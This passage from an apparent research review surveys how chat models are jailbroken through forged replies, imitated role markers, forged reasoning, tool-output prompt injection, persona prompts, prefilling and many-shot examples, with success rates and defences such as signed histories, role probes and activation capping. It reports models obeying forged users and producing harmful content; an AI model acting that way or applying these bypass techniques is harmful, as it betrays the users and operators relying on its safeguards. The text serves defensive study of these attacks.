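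They propose that the company either keep the history on its own servers, which is expensive at scale, or sign each reply cryptographically. Only the company can produce a valid signature, and it stops matching if anybody alters the text. Either remedy would hinder developers who write sample replies for legitimate reasons, unless the company exempted them.

Open-weight models are harder to protect because the user runs the software. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the signature check into the model, but someone with the weights could presumably train it out. Neither remedy helps when the forgery is inside a user's message, since the user did send that message.

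### Role markers in ordinary text

In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this second weakness. Post-training teaches a model to rely on its chat template, but users don't have to follow it. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

Without the template's markers, Llama 3's rate of harmful replies rose from 0% to 50%. With a template from OpenAI instead, the rate was only 0.2%. Llama 3 evidently didn't need its own markers to answer as the Assistant, as long as the text still looked like a chat. Without any chat format, it may have stopped writing as the Assistant, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it continued a request for a poem as a programmer's notebook. Vicuna, a weaker model, gave harmful replies 38% of the time with the unfamiliar template.

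Jiang and colleagues also trained Vicuna on prompts of this kind, which brought the success rate of every attack they tried below 7%. Vicuna's score on a ten-point test of conversation quality fell from 6.28 to 6.02.

Special tokens should prevent users from forging role markers. If a user types the characters of a marker, the software can split them into ordinary tokens, so that the real special token appears only where the template put it. A model can then identify the speaker by finding the last real special token and reading the role that follows it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer with two layers can follow this rule. Chat models often don't follow it, even though they are far larger.

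### Judging the speaker by the sound of the text

To measure how strongly models rely on style to identify a speaker, Ye and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activations. They put each passage of ordinary web text inside the tags of five different roles in turn, and trained the probes to predict from the activations which tags surrounded it. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only how the tags affect the activations. On new text, the probes estimate how strongly the model represents each token as, say, the user's words or its own reasoning.

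The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as the user's words.

The pattern held in 200 conversations with four open models. User-written text inside tool tags still scored 76–88% as the user's. Text written by the Assistant was even harder to relabel, scoring 85–98% as the Assistant's. This may explain why made-up labels didn't weaken many-shot jailbreaking in Claude 2.0. If an example answer sounds like the Assistant, the model may treat it as its own earlier reply regardless of the label. However, nobody has run these probes on Claude 2.0.

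Ye and colleagues then tested whether the confusion affects behaviour. They took 313 harmful requests and added to each a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning, with the conclusion that the request was permissible. Without the passage, six OpenAI models gave harmful replies at most 4% of the time. With it, the three GPT-5 models did so 17–52% of the time, and the other three did so more than 80%.

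The researchers varied the quality of the user's argument to test whether the attack depended on its being convincing. Absurd justifications, such as that the user was wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. If the attack had depended on a convincing argument, the absurd justifications should have failed.

Next, they had another model reword the passages, keeping the argument but removing the style of the target's reasoning. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure reduced it to 26%. The probe showed a similar drop. The original forgeries scored 79% as reasoning, higher than the model's real reasoning at 68%, while the reworded ones scored 29%.

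Ye and colleagues also sorted 626 attempts by their probe scores. The success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest. This result adds less independent evidence than it appears to, because half the attempts were the reworded ones, which were already known to score low and fail. Style could also affect success if the model had learned to act on conclusions phrased like its safety reasoning wherever they appear, without mistaking who wrote them.

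Their second test mostly avoids this problem. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, had to summarise a web page containing a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads. The instruction was always to send out a private file, but the researchers varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the injection's success rate rose from 2% when the instruction scored lowest as the user's words to 70% when it scored highest. The relationship held after they controlled for which role the surrounding text claimed. This is fairly good evidence that the misattribution itself matters, although it comes from a single model.

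In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as a system prompt whatever its tags, while a real system prompt placed 100 tokens in scored only about 5% as one. A character set up at the beginning might therefore gain some authority from its position. The forged reasoning started with a low score that rose as the passage continued. Ye and colleagues suggest that many-shot prompts work by a similar build-up, but they didn't test this. If they are right, extra examples would strengthen the model's representation of who is speaking, which is distinct from its representation of that speaker's character.

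The probes may be less reliable in other settings. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports an exploratory test of similar probes as injection detectors. They scored between 0.63 and 0.82 for a Qwen and a Gemma model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Content and structure as separate cues

Edelman and colleagues agree that models misjudge who is speaking but doubt that style fully explains these errors. They distinguish content cues (the style and meaning of a message) from structure cues (anything that looks like a message boundary or role label).

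To separate the effects of content and structure, the researchers asked models whether a snippet of a conversation had come from a tool. In one version, the snippet was part of a real message that the researchers had moved into another speaker's turn, so the content was misleading. In the other, all the messages were random web text, with imitation role markers around some of it, so only the structure was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was fooled by imitation markers but hardly ever by content. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to content than to markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they don't show that a model always relies on the same cue.

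Edelman and colleagues then combined both cues in attacks on agents. A tool's output contained a forged continuation of the conversation, in which the user seemed to ask for something new. As a control, they had the real user make the same requests. A model might refuse these whoever made them, so a low attack success rate alone would not show that it could recognise who was speaking.

| Model | Obeyed the real user | Obeyed the forged user | Ratio |
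| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

GPT-5.4 obeyed the forged user almost as often as the real one. Without the control, Claude Opus 5 would look like one of the safer models, since it carried out only 30% of the forged requests. In fact it refused most of the real user's requests too, and there is no sign that it could tell the two apart. (Its ratio above 100% is within the margin of error.)

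This experiment made the attack fairly easy because the tools passed on the text without altering any characters. The benchmark's usual output format alters some characters, and with that format the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 87% and the attack on Opus 5 failed. When the researchers switched to another common format and adapted the attack, the ratio for Opus 5 was 84%. The failure therefore seems to have depended more on the format than on Opus 5's ability to tell who was speaking.

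### Training against one cue

Edelman and colleagues studied what models learn when developers train them to resist injected instructions, beginning with a tiny transformer and artificial conversations. After the equivalent of post-training, the network inferred who was speaking from the content of a message. They then trained it on messages whose content suggested the wrong speaker. It learned to ignore content and rely on role markers instead, but it accepted imitation markers as readily as real ones. No training conversations after the first stage contained imitations, so trusting any marker worked as well in training as trusting only real ones.

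They repeated the experiment by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, one against each kind of cue. The table shows how often each version identified the right speaker on forgeries that weren't in its training data.

| Test | Original | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No forgery | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
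| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each copy became perfect on the cue it was trained against but learned little or nothing about the other. A developer who tested a copy only on that first cue would conclude that the problem was solved. Edelman and colleagues didn't fine-tune a copy against both cues at once. They accept that such training might stop these attacks, but doubt that it would teach a model the right rule.

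### Checking the model's belief against the record

Their own defence relies on the software running the model, which can always identify which text came from a tool. If a probe shows that the model treats part of a tool's output as something else, the software can flag it before the model acts.

Asking the model directly who wrote each passage detected every injection in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. But when the injected text also included instructions for answering that question, detection fell to 0% in Gemma and 25% in Qwen, while the probe still detected every injection.

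Edelman and colleagues trained their probe on whole conversations made of random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single passages of real text. The change made the probe much better at detecting injections. It caught more than 99% of those that had succeeded against the model at least once in eight runs, and it flagged none of the harmless test material. It also outperformed probes trained on examples of injections. They didn't test text designed to evade the probe, and the probe can't detect an injection that succeeds without impersonating anyone.

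A role probe would also not help against the Context Compliance Attack, because the software's record lists the Assistant as the author of the forged reply, and the model assigns it the same role. Signed histories and role probes therefore protect against different forgeries, and a company would need both.

### How much the real special token matters

A month earlier, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) had reached a different conclusion about markers in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They put forged markers into a tool's output and changed only how the software converted them into tokens. In one condition, each marker became the real special token, and in the other, the same characters became several ordinary tokens. They split other words in the first condition so that both had the same number of tokens. The table shows how often four open models called the attacker's harmful tool in these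 two conditions and in a third that used plain words as role labels.

| Model | Real special tokens | Same characters, ordinary tokens | Plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 75% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 40% | 52% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 26% | 31% |

In three of the four models, most of the attack's success came from the special token. Qwen3-8B was the exception because it could use reasoning to infer from the text that a new turn seemed to have begun. When the researchers suppressed its reasoning, the difference between the first two conditions grew from 8 points to 50.

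A likely explanation is that post-training shows a model real markers only where a turn really starts or ends, so the model learns to treat the token as a sign that new instructions may follow. This fits the finding that the post-trained model gave the real token more weight than the base model did in all three pairs compared.

These results support a simple defence: converting any marker that arrives in outside text into ordinary tokens. A standard software option does this, but only for tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Zhan and colleagues checked the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found 67 distinct configurations. Of these, 33 did not declare the tokens that mark tool calls and tool output, which is where injections usually arrive. The defence is also weaker against an attacker who searches for other ways to write the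 markers, which brought the success rate within 2 to 12 points of the rate with no defence.

The two studies disagree about how much protection the defence gives. Zhan and colleagues found that the basic attack became much less effective against three models once it contained no real special tokens. Edelman and colleagues also used forgeries without real special tokens, but GPT-5.4 obeyed them about as often as it obeyed the user. They comment that the attack still works on modern models "when implemented correctly".

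Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the forgeries. Zhan and colleagues used one short, fixed block, whereas Edelman and colleagues imitated a whole exchange, so the content as well as the markers suggested real turns. The models also differed. If leading models infer turns from the text, as Qwen3-8B did, they would hardly need the real token. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, because hosted interfaces accept text but don't let the caller choose the tokens. For now, the defence looks worthwhile for open models but can't be the only one.

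The results are also hard to reconcile with the view of Ye and colleagues that tags matter little compared with style. However, the two groups measured different things: Ye and colleagues used a probe to read how the model represents the source of each word, while Zhan and colleagues recorded what the model did. A special token might signal a new instruction without much changing how the model represents the source of the words after it.

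### A mistaken speaker or a different character

Suppose a polite shop clerk finds a note, in what looks like the manager's handwriting, telling him to give a stranger a refund. If he pays, he is still the same polite, obedient clerk, but he is wrong about who wrote the note.

The attacks on agents look much the same. When GPT-5.4 obeyed a forged user, it did what the Assistant is supposed to do for a real one, and the control shows that it was about as willing to obey either. Forged reasoning also works without a new character. The model behaves as if it had already checked the request against its rules and found it acceptable, which is why the quality of the argument made so little difference. In both cases, a high success rate measures how often the model fails to identify the speaker, and is almost no evidence that it is holding on to an unsafe character.

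The forged replies of Russinovich and Salem are a less clear case. The template labelled the false text as the Assistant's, so the model didn't misread any cue. It could have doubted the text only by noticing that the words weren't its own, which models rarely do unprompted. Several explanations for why it continued would fit the same reply. It might have inferred that the speaker doesn't refuse, kept a promise it seemed to have made, or assumed that the subject was acceptable because it had apparently discussed it before.

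Role confusion is compatible with the character reading and may be a precondition for it. A model that infers its character from its own earlier words must identify which words are its own. On that view, an example answer counts as evidence about the Assistant only if the model attributes it to the Assistant, so better attribution would weaken any jailbreak that supplies such answers from outside. It wouldn't stop persona instructions, which the user writes openly and the model can follow without mistaking who is speaking.

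## Measurements inside the network

An attack success rate doesn't show whether a model took on another character, failed to detect that the request was harmful, or detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers with an open model's weights can look for these differences in its activations, the numbers it calculates to predict each next token. Each token has its own list of several thousand numbers, which every layer takes as input and adds to.

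Researchers usually measure a property by finding a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to it. They average the activations over texts that have the property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. How far a new activation lies along this direction indicates how strongly the property is present. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model is writing (steering), or copy activations from one run of the model into another (patching). Reading activations shows what information the network holds, while steering and patching change the calculation and so can show whether that information affects the reply.

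If a jailbreak works by changing the model's character, the model's activations should resemble those of a model playing another role, and the resemblance should last for a while. If it works as a bypass, the activations should look normal until the reply begins.

### 275 roles and one axis

Lu and colleagues studied three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether the model being studied had really played the role in each reply, and the researchers averaged the activations over the replies in which it had.

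Just 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The largest dimension ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, and it was nearly the same in all three models. When a model answered the questions without a role, its activations lay at the consultants' end of this dimension and somewhere in the middle of the others.

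Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation without a role minus the average over all fully played roles. Part of this axis seems to exist before post-training. When they steered base models along it, the models' completions of sentences about the speaker's job shifted towards therapists and consultants and away from religious callings. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character that the base model could already write.

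However, the axis is a coarse measure. All the role dimensions together accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, and much of the rest probably reflects what the replies were about.

The opposite end of the axis may also reflect genre as much as character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that each respond to a recognisable pattern. Nearly all the features in one group were almost inactive when the model wrote as the Assistant, active in some role-play and most active in stories. Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model between the Assistant and a role. A model that takes on a persona may therefore be partly switching to writing fiction.

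### Steering a persona jailbreak

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the models along it at every token. When Qwen was steered away from the Assistant and told to be an economist, it stopped calling itself a language model and gave its birthplace as São Paulo. Gemma and Llama produced mystical, theatrical prose when steered to the extreme.

They then sampled 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah and colleagues' material. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of replies were harmful with the personas, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without them. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the rate considerably, and the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing. For example, when asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, Llama in the role of a violent eco-extremist proposed vandalism, while the steered version proposed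 a boycott.

This is good evidence that this particular jailbreak works through the character. Shah and colleagues' questions were mild, so much of the harm came from the persona, and steering the models back towards the Assistant removed much of it. Steering them away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful responses only slightly, perhaps because the personas had already moved them most of the way in that direction.

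The effect also appears with openly harmful requests and outside English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, combined an older persona jailbreak with 315 requests in each of nine languages. Qwen 3 32B gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of them. Strong steering towards the Assistant reduced that share to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%.

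### Capping the drift

Constant steering also changes replies that were fine to begin with. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when a model moves too far from the Assistant. If h is the activation at some token, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ a threshold, capping replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The product h·v is the activation's position on the axis. Suppose τ is 5. At position 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. At position 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the activation to position 5. The formula changes only the activation's position along the axis.

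The researchers set the threshold at about the average position of an ordinary Assistant reply and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful replies to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings from many using the same measures, so the reduction might be a little smaller on new prompts.

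Cutting the original rates by 60% would still leave roughly 26–35% of replies harmful, far more than without a persona. Either the axis misses part of what it is to be the Assistant, or the persona prompts also work in some other way. The first explanation is plausible because Lu and colleagues write that the assumption of a single straight direction is "likely flawed", and the second because persona prompts usually contain instructions as well as a character.

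The threshold is also specific to English. Yoo and colleagues rebuilt the axis in 31 languages, using a smaller set of roles and questions. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one, and the Swahili axis scored 0.38. Two separate English runs scored 0.97 against each other. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state lay below the English threshold, so an English cap would alter ordinary replies. The gap was largest for languages with little text on the web.

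Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model starts out closer to role-playing in those languages, so a persona doesn't have to move it as far, which would help explain why jailbreaks work better in them. But the model fully played its role in only 38% of replies in the languages with the least text, compared with 82% in those with the most. This is hard to reconcile with roles being easier to reach.

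### How long a model stays away from the Assistant

To see how a model's position changes during a conversation, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. None of these simulated users attempted a jailbreak. Requests for help with code or writing kept all three models near the Assistant, while conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them steadily away.

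Ding and colleagues, by contrast, found that coding sessions changed many models' manner. But they used long agent sessions and judged the wording of answers instead of measuring activations. They also found that compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a summary, didn't reliably undo the change.

Lu and colleagues next tried to predict a model's position from the user's latest message alone. Across 15,000 messages, the message explained 53–77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

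The model seems to take up a new position in response to each message, which would mean that an established character has little persistence of its own. If each message had instead moved the model a little further from its previous position, the messages should have predicted the movement well, but they did not.

Lu and colleagues add an important qualification to that conclusion, which is that what the user writes also depends on the conversation so far. Someone who has spent ten turns on a bereavement will probably write about it again in the eleventh, so the latest message carries a good deal of information about the earlier ones. Movements between neighbouring turns may also be small and noisy, which would make them hard to predict from anything. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the earlier conversation, an experimenter would have to send the same message after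 different histories.

Another experiment more closely resembled a jailbreak. The researchers gave the model one of the 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions in the second turn. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained about 15–27% of the variation. The correlation doesn't show that a character persists by itself, because the instruction to play the role was still in the context at the second turn and may have caused both the position and the harm.

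An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Replies near the Assistant's end were very rarely followed by harm. Distance from the Assistant thus seems to make harm possible, and the character helps determine whether it happens. Unlike Shah and colleagues, Lu and colleagues hadn't chosen the roles to suit the questions, so the demon's compliance went beyond what its instructions asked for, which is hard to explain under the pattern reading.

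Even a character that affects behaviour can fade quickly. In one conversation, a persona prompt made Qwen play an information broker who dealt in insider tips. Qwen's measured position moved away from the Assistant, and it answered several unethical questions. Questions about the broker's past moved it further away, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader might research shares, brought it back. After enough of these requests, it was in the Assistant's normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had complied every time until then.

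This result comes from a single conversation, and half the runs still complied. But it is consistent with the finding that personas fade when users ask for help with ordinary tasks, perhaps because each helpful explanation is something the Assistant would write.

None of the three models was a leading one even when the study appeared in January 2026, and none used reasoning. The simulated users may also have behaved differently from real users.

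### What prefilling leaves intact

When a model adopts a persona, its activations change along with its behaviour. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon examined what happens when someone instead writes the opening of the model's reply, using four small chat models (SmolLM2, Phi-3-mini and two versions of Qwen2.5). A probe scored how harmful each request was, from 0 to 1, based on the activations at the request's last token.

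In the smaller Qwen model, a short prefilled phrase of agreement reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered had an average harm score of 0.975, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. In the other models, the answered requests scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

Kwon points out that the scores had to be the same with and without the prefill. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so words in the reply can't change the activations at the request. His finding is that the scores were high, which means that a failure to detect the harm wasn't why these models complied.

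The harm score still had some influence. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the score predicted which requests it would refuse somewhat better than chance (0.63–0.72, where 0.5 is chance). But the probe partly reflects wording. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful requests phrased like its training data and 0.49 for harmful requests from another collection.

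Kwon then used patching to find where refusal fails. He first replaced the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful requests, and refusal returned to 100%. Using the average from *harmless* requests had the same effect. Almost any replacement broke the continuation and made the model fall back on refusing, which is why such experiments need controls.

A more careful version passed this test. Kwon measured how the activations early in a refusal differed from those early in a prefilled reply, and averaged the difference over 260 requests. He then added it to prefilled replies to 100 other requests, with these results:

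| Where Kwon added the refusing state | Replies that refused |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | about 0% |
| Start of the reply only | 13% |
| First half | 74% |
| Whole reply | 78% |
| First half, with a random change of the same size | 0% |

The same procedure restored the refusal rate to 69% in Phi-3-mini. In the Qwen model, it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by only 6 percentage points, so it didn't make the model refuse everything.

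"Half" here means half of a short stretch of text. In a related experiment, Kwon added the harm direction instead of the full refusing state, over a reply made up of the prefilled phrase and the next 18 tokens. Adding the direction to the first half restored refusal to 42%, as much as adding it throughout. When it was added to the second half, refusal reached only 6%, even at double strength. The important positions therefore extend past the first token but number only about a dozen. This agrees well with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

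### Ordinary text continuation

A prefill could work by suppressing the model's safety training, or the model could just be continuing the text in front of it. To test this, Kwon blocked the model's attention to the prefilled words early in the reply, so that it could no longer draw on them directly. As a control, he removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. He also repeated the test on the base model, which has no safety training to suppress.

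| Condition | Chat model: refusals | Chat model: harmful content | Base model: harmful content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill, nothing cut | 3% | 51% | 64% |
| Attention to the prefill cut | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Equal attention cut elsewhere | 1% | 50% | 64% |

Harmful content fell steeply in both models, and in a base model with 7 billion parameters it fell from 68% to 30%. The prefilled words evidently sustain a harmful reply in much the same way whether or not a model has had safety training. When their influence weakens, the chat model sometimes refuses, while the base model just produces less coherent harmful text. Kwon concludes that prefilling works mainly through ordinary text continuation, with a small contribution from safety training.

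The cut restored far fewer refusals than the refusing state did. One reason is that the cut couldn't affect the first new token, which the model computes at the last prefilled word. After that, the model also has its own compliant words to continue from.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found signs of the same competition in individual attention heads. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when they placed a sentence inviting the model to continue just after the user's message instead of inside it. In Llama 2 7B chat, strengthening three "continuation" heads raised the success rate on one set of requests from 16% to 64%, while strengthening three "safety" heads lowered it to 4%. The directions of these effects were expected, because they had sorted the heads by whether switching them off raised or lowered that rate, but the size of the effects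 shows that a few heads can strongly influence whether the model continues or refuses.

On the role-play view, however, continuing a text can itself involve playing a character. Kwon's base model may have inferred a speaker who had agreed to help and written what that speaker would write next. The experiment is evidence against a special mechanism for suppressing refusal, but it doesn't show whether the continuation involves a character.

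The evidence also has practical limits. Kwon worked alone, ran all the experiments on only two models, and mostly used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. He counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases, although a separate count of harmful content moved in the opposite direction, as expected. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, prefilling was less effective (24% of replies were still refusals), and cutting attention didn't clearly restore refusals. The results may not carry over to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually refuses despite a prefill.

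### Recognising harm without refusing

Role-play prompts leave a similar gap between recognizing harm and refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the difference in the model's activations. When role-play overcame a refusal, 75–80% of the usual difference remained at the request itself, but only 9–14% remained at the template tokens that open the Assistant's turn. For requests that the model still refused, 26–30% remained at those tokens, so even a weak signal there could be enough to produce a refusal.

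In Llama 3.1 8B, patching replaced the output of three attention heads with their output from a prompt without the fictional scenario, which reduced harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. The opposite replacement raised it by only 20 points, so these heads are part of the cause but can't account for the whole effect. Steering was less precise than patching. In Gemma, it increased refusals of harmless requests by 87 percentage points, which would make steering useless as a defence.

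*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a persona prompt left the harm signal intact and weakened the refusal signal. The study covered two other attacks, which don't seed a character. Rewording the request removed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and hiding the request in computer code weakened both. Rewording succeeded even though the refusal signal was active, so that signal can't be sufficient for a refusal. During the replies to the persona and reworded prompts, both signals became strong again, apparently too late to change the outcome.

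Chua and colleagues trained models to activate the two signals together, which reduced the average success rate of four attacks to less than a quarter. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so the link between the signals may account for only part of the reduction.

The pattern extends to attacks that build up over a conversation. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three methods that move gradually toward a harmful goal over at most ten turns. One escalates from innocent questions, another goes through a network of fictional actors, and the third plans a strategy in advance. They tested these on chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

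Husieva and Alvarez found that the model's activations distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones more clearly as the turns went on, which suggests that the gradual approach doesn't work by hiding the harm. The distinction was clearest when the model was given the whole conversation, and weaker when it was given only the latest message or the same text combined into a single message. The direction in the activations that marked harm was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

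These results are correlations. The messages probably became more openly harmful towards the end, which would make the conversations easier to tell apart whatever the model was doing. Husieva and Alvarez also describe an earlier study of the escalating method, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which the model's activations during its reply moved towards those of harmless text. That study used only five attacks on one model and measured the reply instead of the user's messages, so both findings can be right.

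Husieva and Alvarez tested real conversations, in which the model had written its own earlier replies. If forged turns work in the same way, their findings weaken the explanation that a model continues a forged conversation because it infers that the topic is acceptable.

### One mechanism or several

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), an early study, suggested that jailbreaks might share a mechanism. It calculated how different types of jailbreak shifted the activations of four chat models. The types included evil personas, a prompt with a few examples, and an instruction to begin the reply in a certain way. Subtracting the shift for one type usually stopped the others too. On average, at most 14% of previously successful attacks still worked, compared with 57–71% after a random change of the same size.

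Anything that makes a model more likely to refuse will stop many kinds of jailbreak, so a remedy that works against several attacks doesn't show that they have the same cause.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that different attacks exploit different features. They used 10,800 jailbreak attempts with 35 methods, and their probes predicted from the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were at least 70% accurate for familiar methods, but often less accurate than chance for a method left out of the training data. But a probe can do well by learning which methods tend to work, which doesn't help with a new method even if all the methods act on the model in the same way.

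The order of computation is a stronger reason to think the mechanisms differ. A prefill comes after both the request and the tokens that open the Assistant's turn, so it can't change the activations at either, whereas a persona prompt comes before both and can. The first three rows of this table summarise Chua and colleagues' measurements, and the last row follows from the position of the prefill.

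| Attack | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | Present | Weakened |
| Rewording | Absent | Present |
| Request hidden in code | Weakened | Weakened |
| Prefilling | Unchanged | Unchanged |

A persona therefore shifts the model from refusal toward compliance before it writes anything, and the model then writes a compliant opening itself. With a prefill, the model is still heading toward a refusal when someone else supplies the opening of its reply. Both methods produce a compliant reply to a request that the model has registered as harmful. Forged speakers work in a third way, since role probes suggest that the model misidentifies who wrote the text.

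The evidence favours several mechanisms with a common weak point, which is that detecting a harmful request doesn't reliably lead to a refusal. The evidence for a changed character is good for persona prompts, where moving the model along the Assistant Axis changes the answers, but much weaker for prefilling. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Kwon measured where a prefilled reply falls on the axis, which would test this directly. If prefilling only bypasses the refusal, the reply should stay near the Assistant's end even while its content is harmful.

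## Experiments that put the safe Assistant back into the context

Steering and capping require access to a model's activations, but anyone who runs a chat service can add text around a user's message. Counter-seeding means adding text that re-establishes the safe Assistant. It is a defence, but it can also measure how strongly a seeded character persists, because the harmful examples or the persona stay in the context and the safe text has to outweigh them.

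Suppose the polite shop clerk's prompt contains 200 rude answers. The shop could add some polite answers before them or a note to him after them. The position of this polite text makes no difference under the simple mixture account, but it should matter if examples act like small training steps.

### Refusals and warnings around a long prompt

Anil and colleagues tested two kinds of safe text as defences on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and many-shot prompts with 8 to 205 examples. The first defence added 20 other harmful questions before the prompt, each with a refusal written by Claude 2.0. The second added a warning paragraph before the prompt, which said that it might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse, and a one-sentence reminder after the question. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the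 warnings. The pattern was similar with shorter prompts.

(The main text of the paper attributes these rates to questions about deception, and the appendix to questions from all categories. The appendix is probably right, because the four categories averaged 59% in the main experiment and deception alone reached 73%.)

The 20 refusals had roughly the effect one would expect against 205 compliant examples. If each refusal cancelled one compliant example, the prompt would act like one with 185, and interpolating between the rates in the main experiment gives a drop of about 3 percentage points. The actual drop of 7 points corresponds to removing about 45 examples, so each refusal cancelled about two. This rough estimate fits any account in which safe examples offset harmful ones. Such an account also explains why Anil and colleagues thought the method impractical, since the defender would need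 more refusals whenever the attacker added examples.

The warnings don't fit that account, because one paragraph and one sentence outweighed 205 examples. An explicit warning may have more effect than an example, or the reminder may have worked because it came last. Anil and colleagues didn't test the paragraph and the sentence separately, so we can't tell which explanation is right. They also didn't check whether the warnings made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless requests.

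### One refusal after the request

Chen and colleagues separated the effect of the added text's content from the effect of its position. Their defence, SafeEnd, appends a single example, a harmful question with a two-sentence refusal, after the user's request. The example is the same for every model and attack.

They first measured what many-shot prompts do to a model's activations. They found the two directions along which activations varied most across a set of harmful and harmless prompts, then plotted where a fixed harmful request fell after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 compliant examples. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the request started among the harmful prompts, moved steadily away as the number of examples grew, and ended among the harmless ones.

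Chen and colleagues call this drift nearly linear, but they doubled the number of examples at each step, so the order of the points doesn't show that every example adds the same amount. The harmful prompts behind the plot are the ones that the models refuse, so the drift could reflect a weaker tendency to refuse instead of a failure to register harm. Chua and colleagues found that persona prompts weaken this tendency. Chen and colleagues didn't plot the same request after 16 harmless examples, which would have shown how much of the drift came from length and format.

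The next table shows the attack success rates before and after the defence. The attacks included ordinary many-shot prompts, a strengthened version of them, and two attacks that unfold over a conversation. One of these two escalates gradually, and the other uses a team of AI agents.

| Model and requests | Many-shot | Strengthened many-shot | Escalation | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
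| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 63.5% → 4.2% | 68.0% → 4.5% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 74.8% → 4.5% | 96.0% → 4.9% | 86.2% → 0% | 88.0% → 0% |
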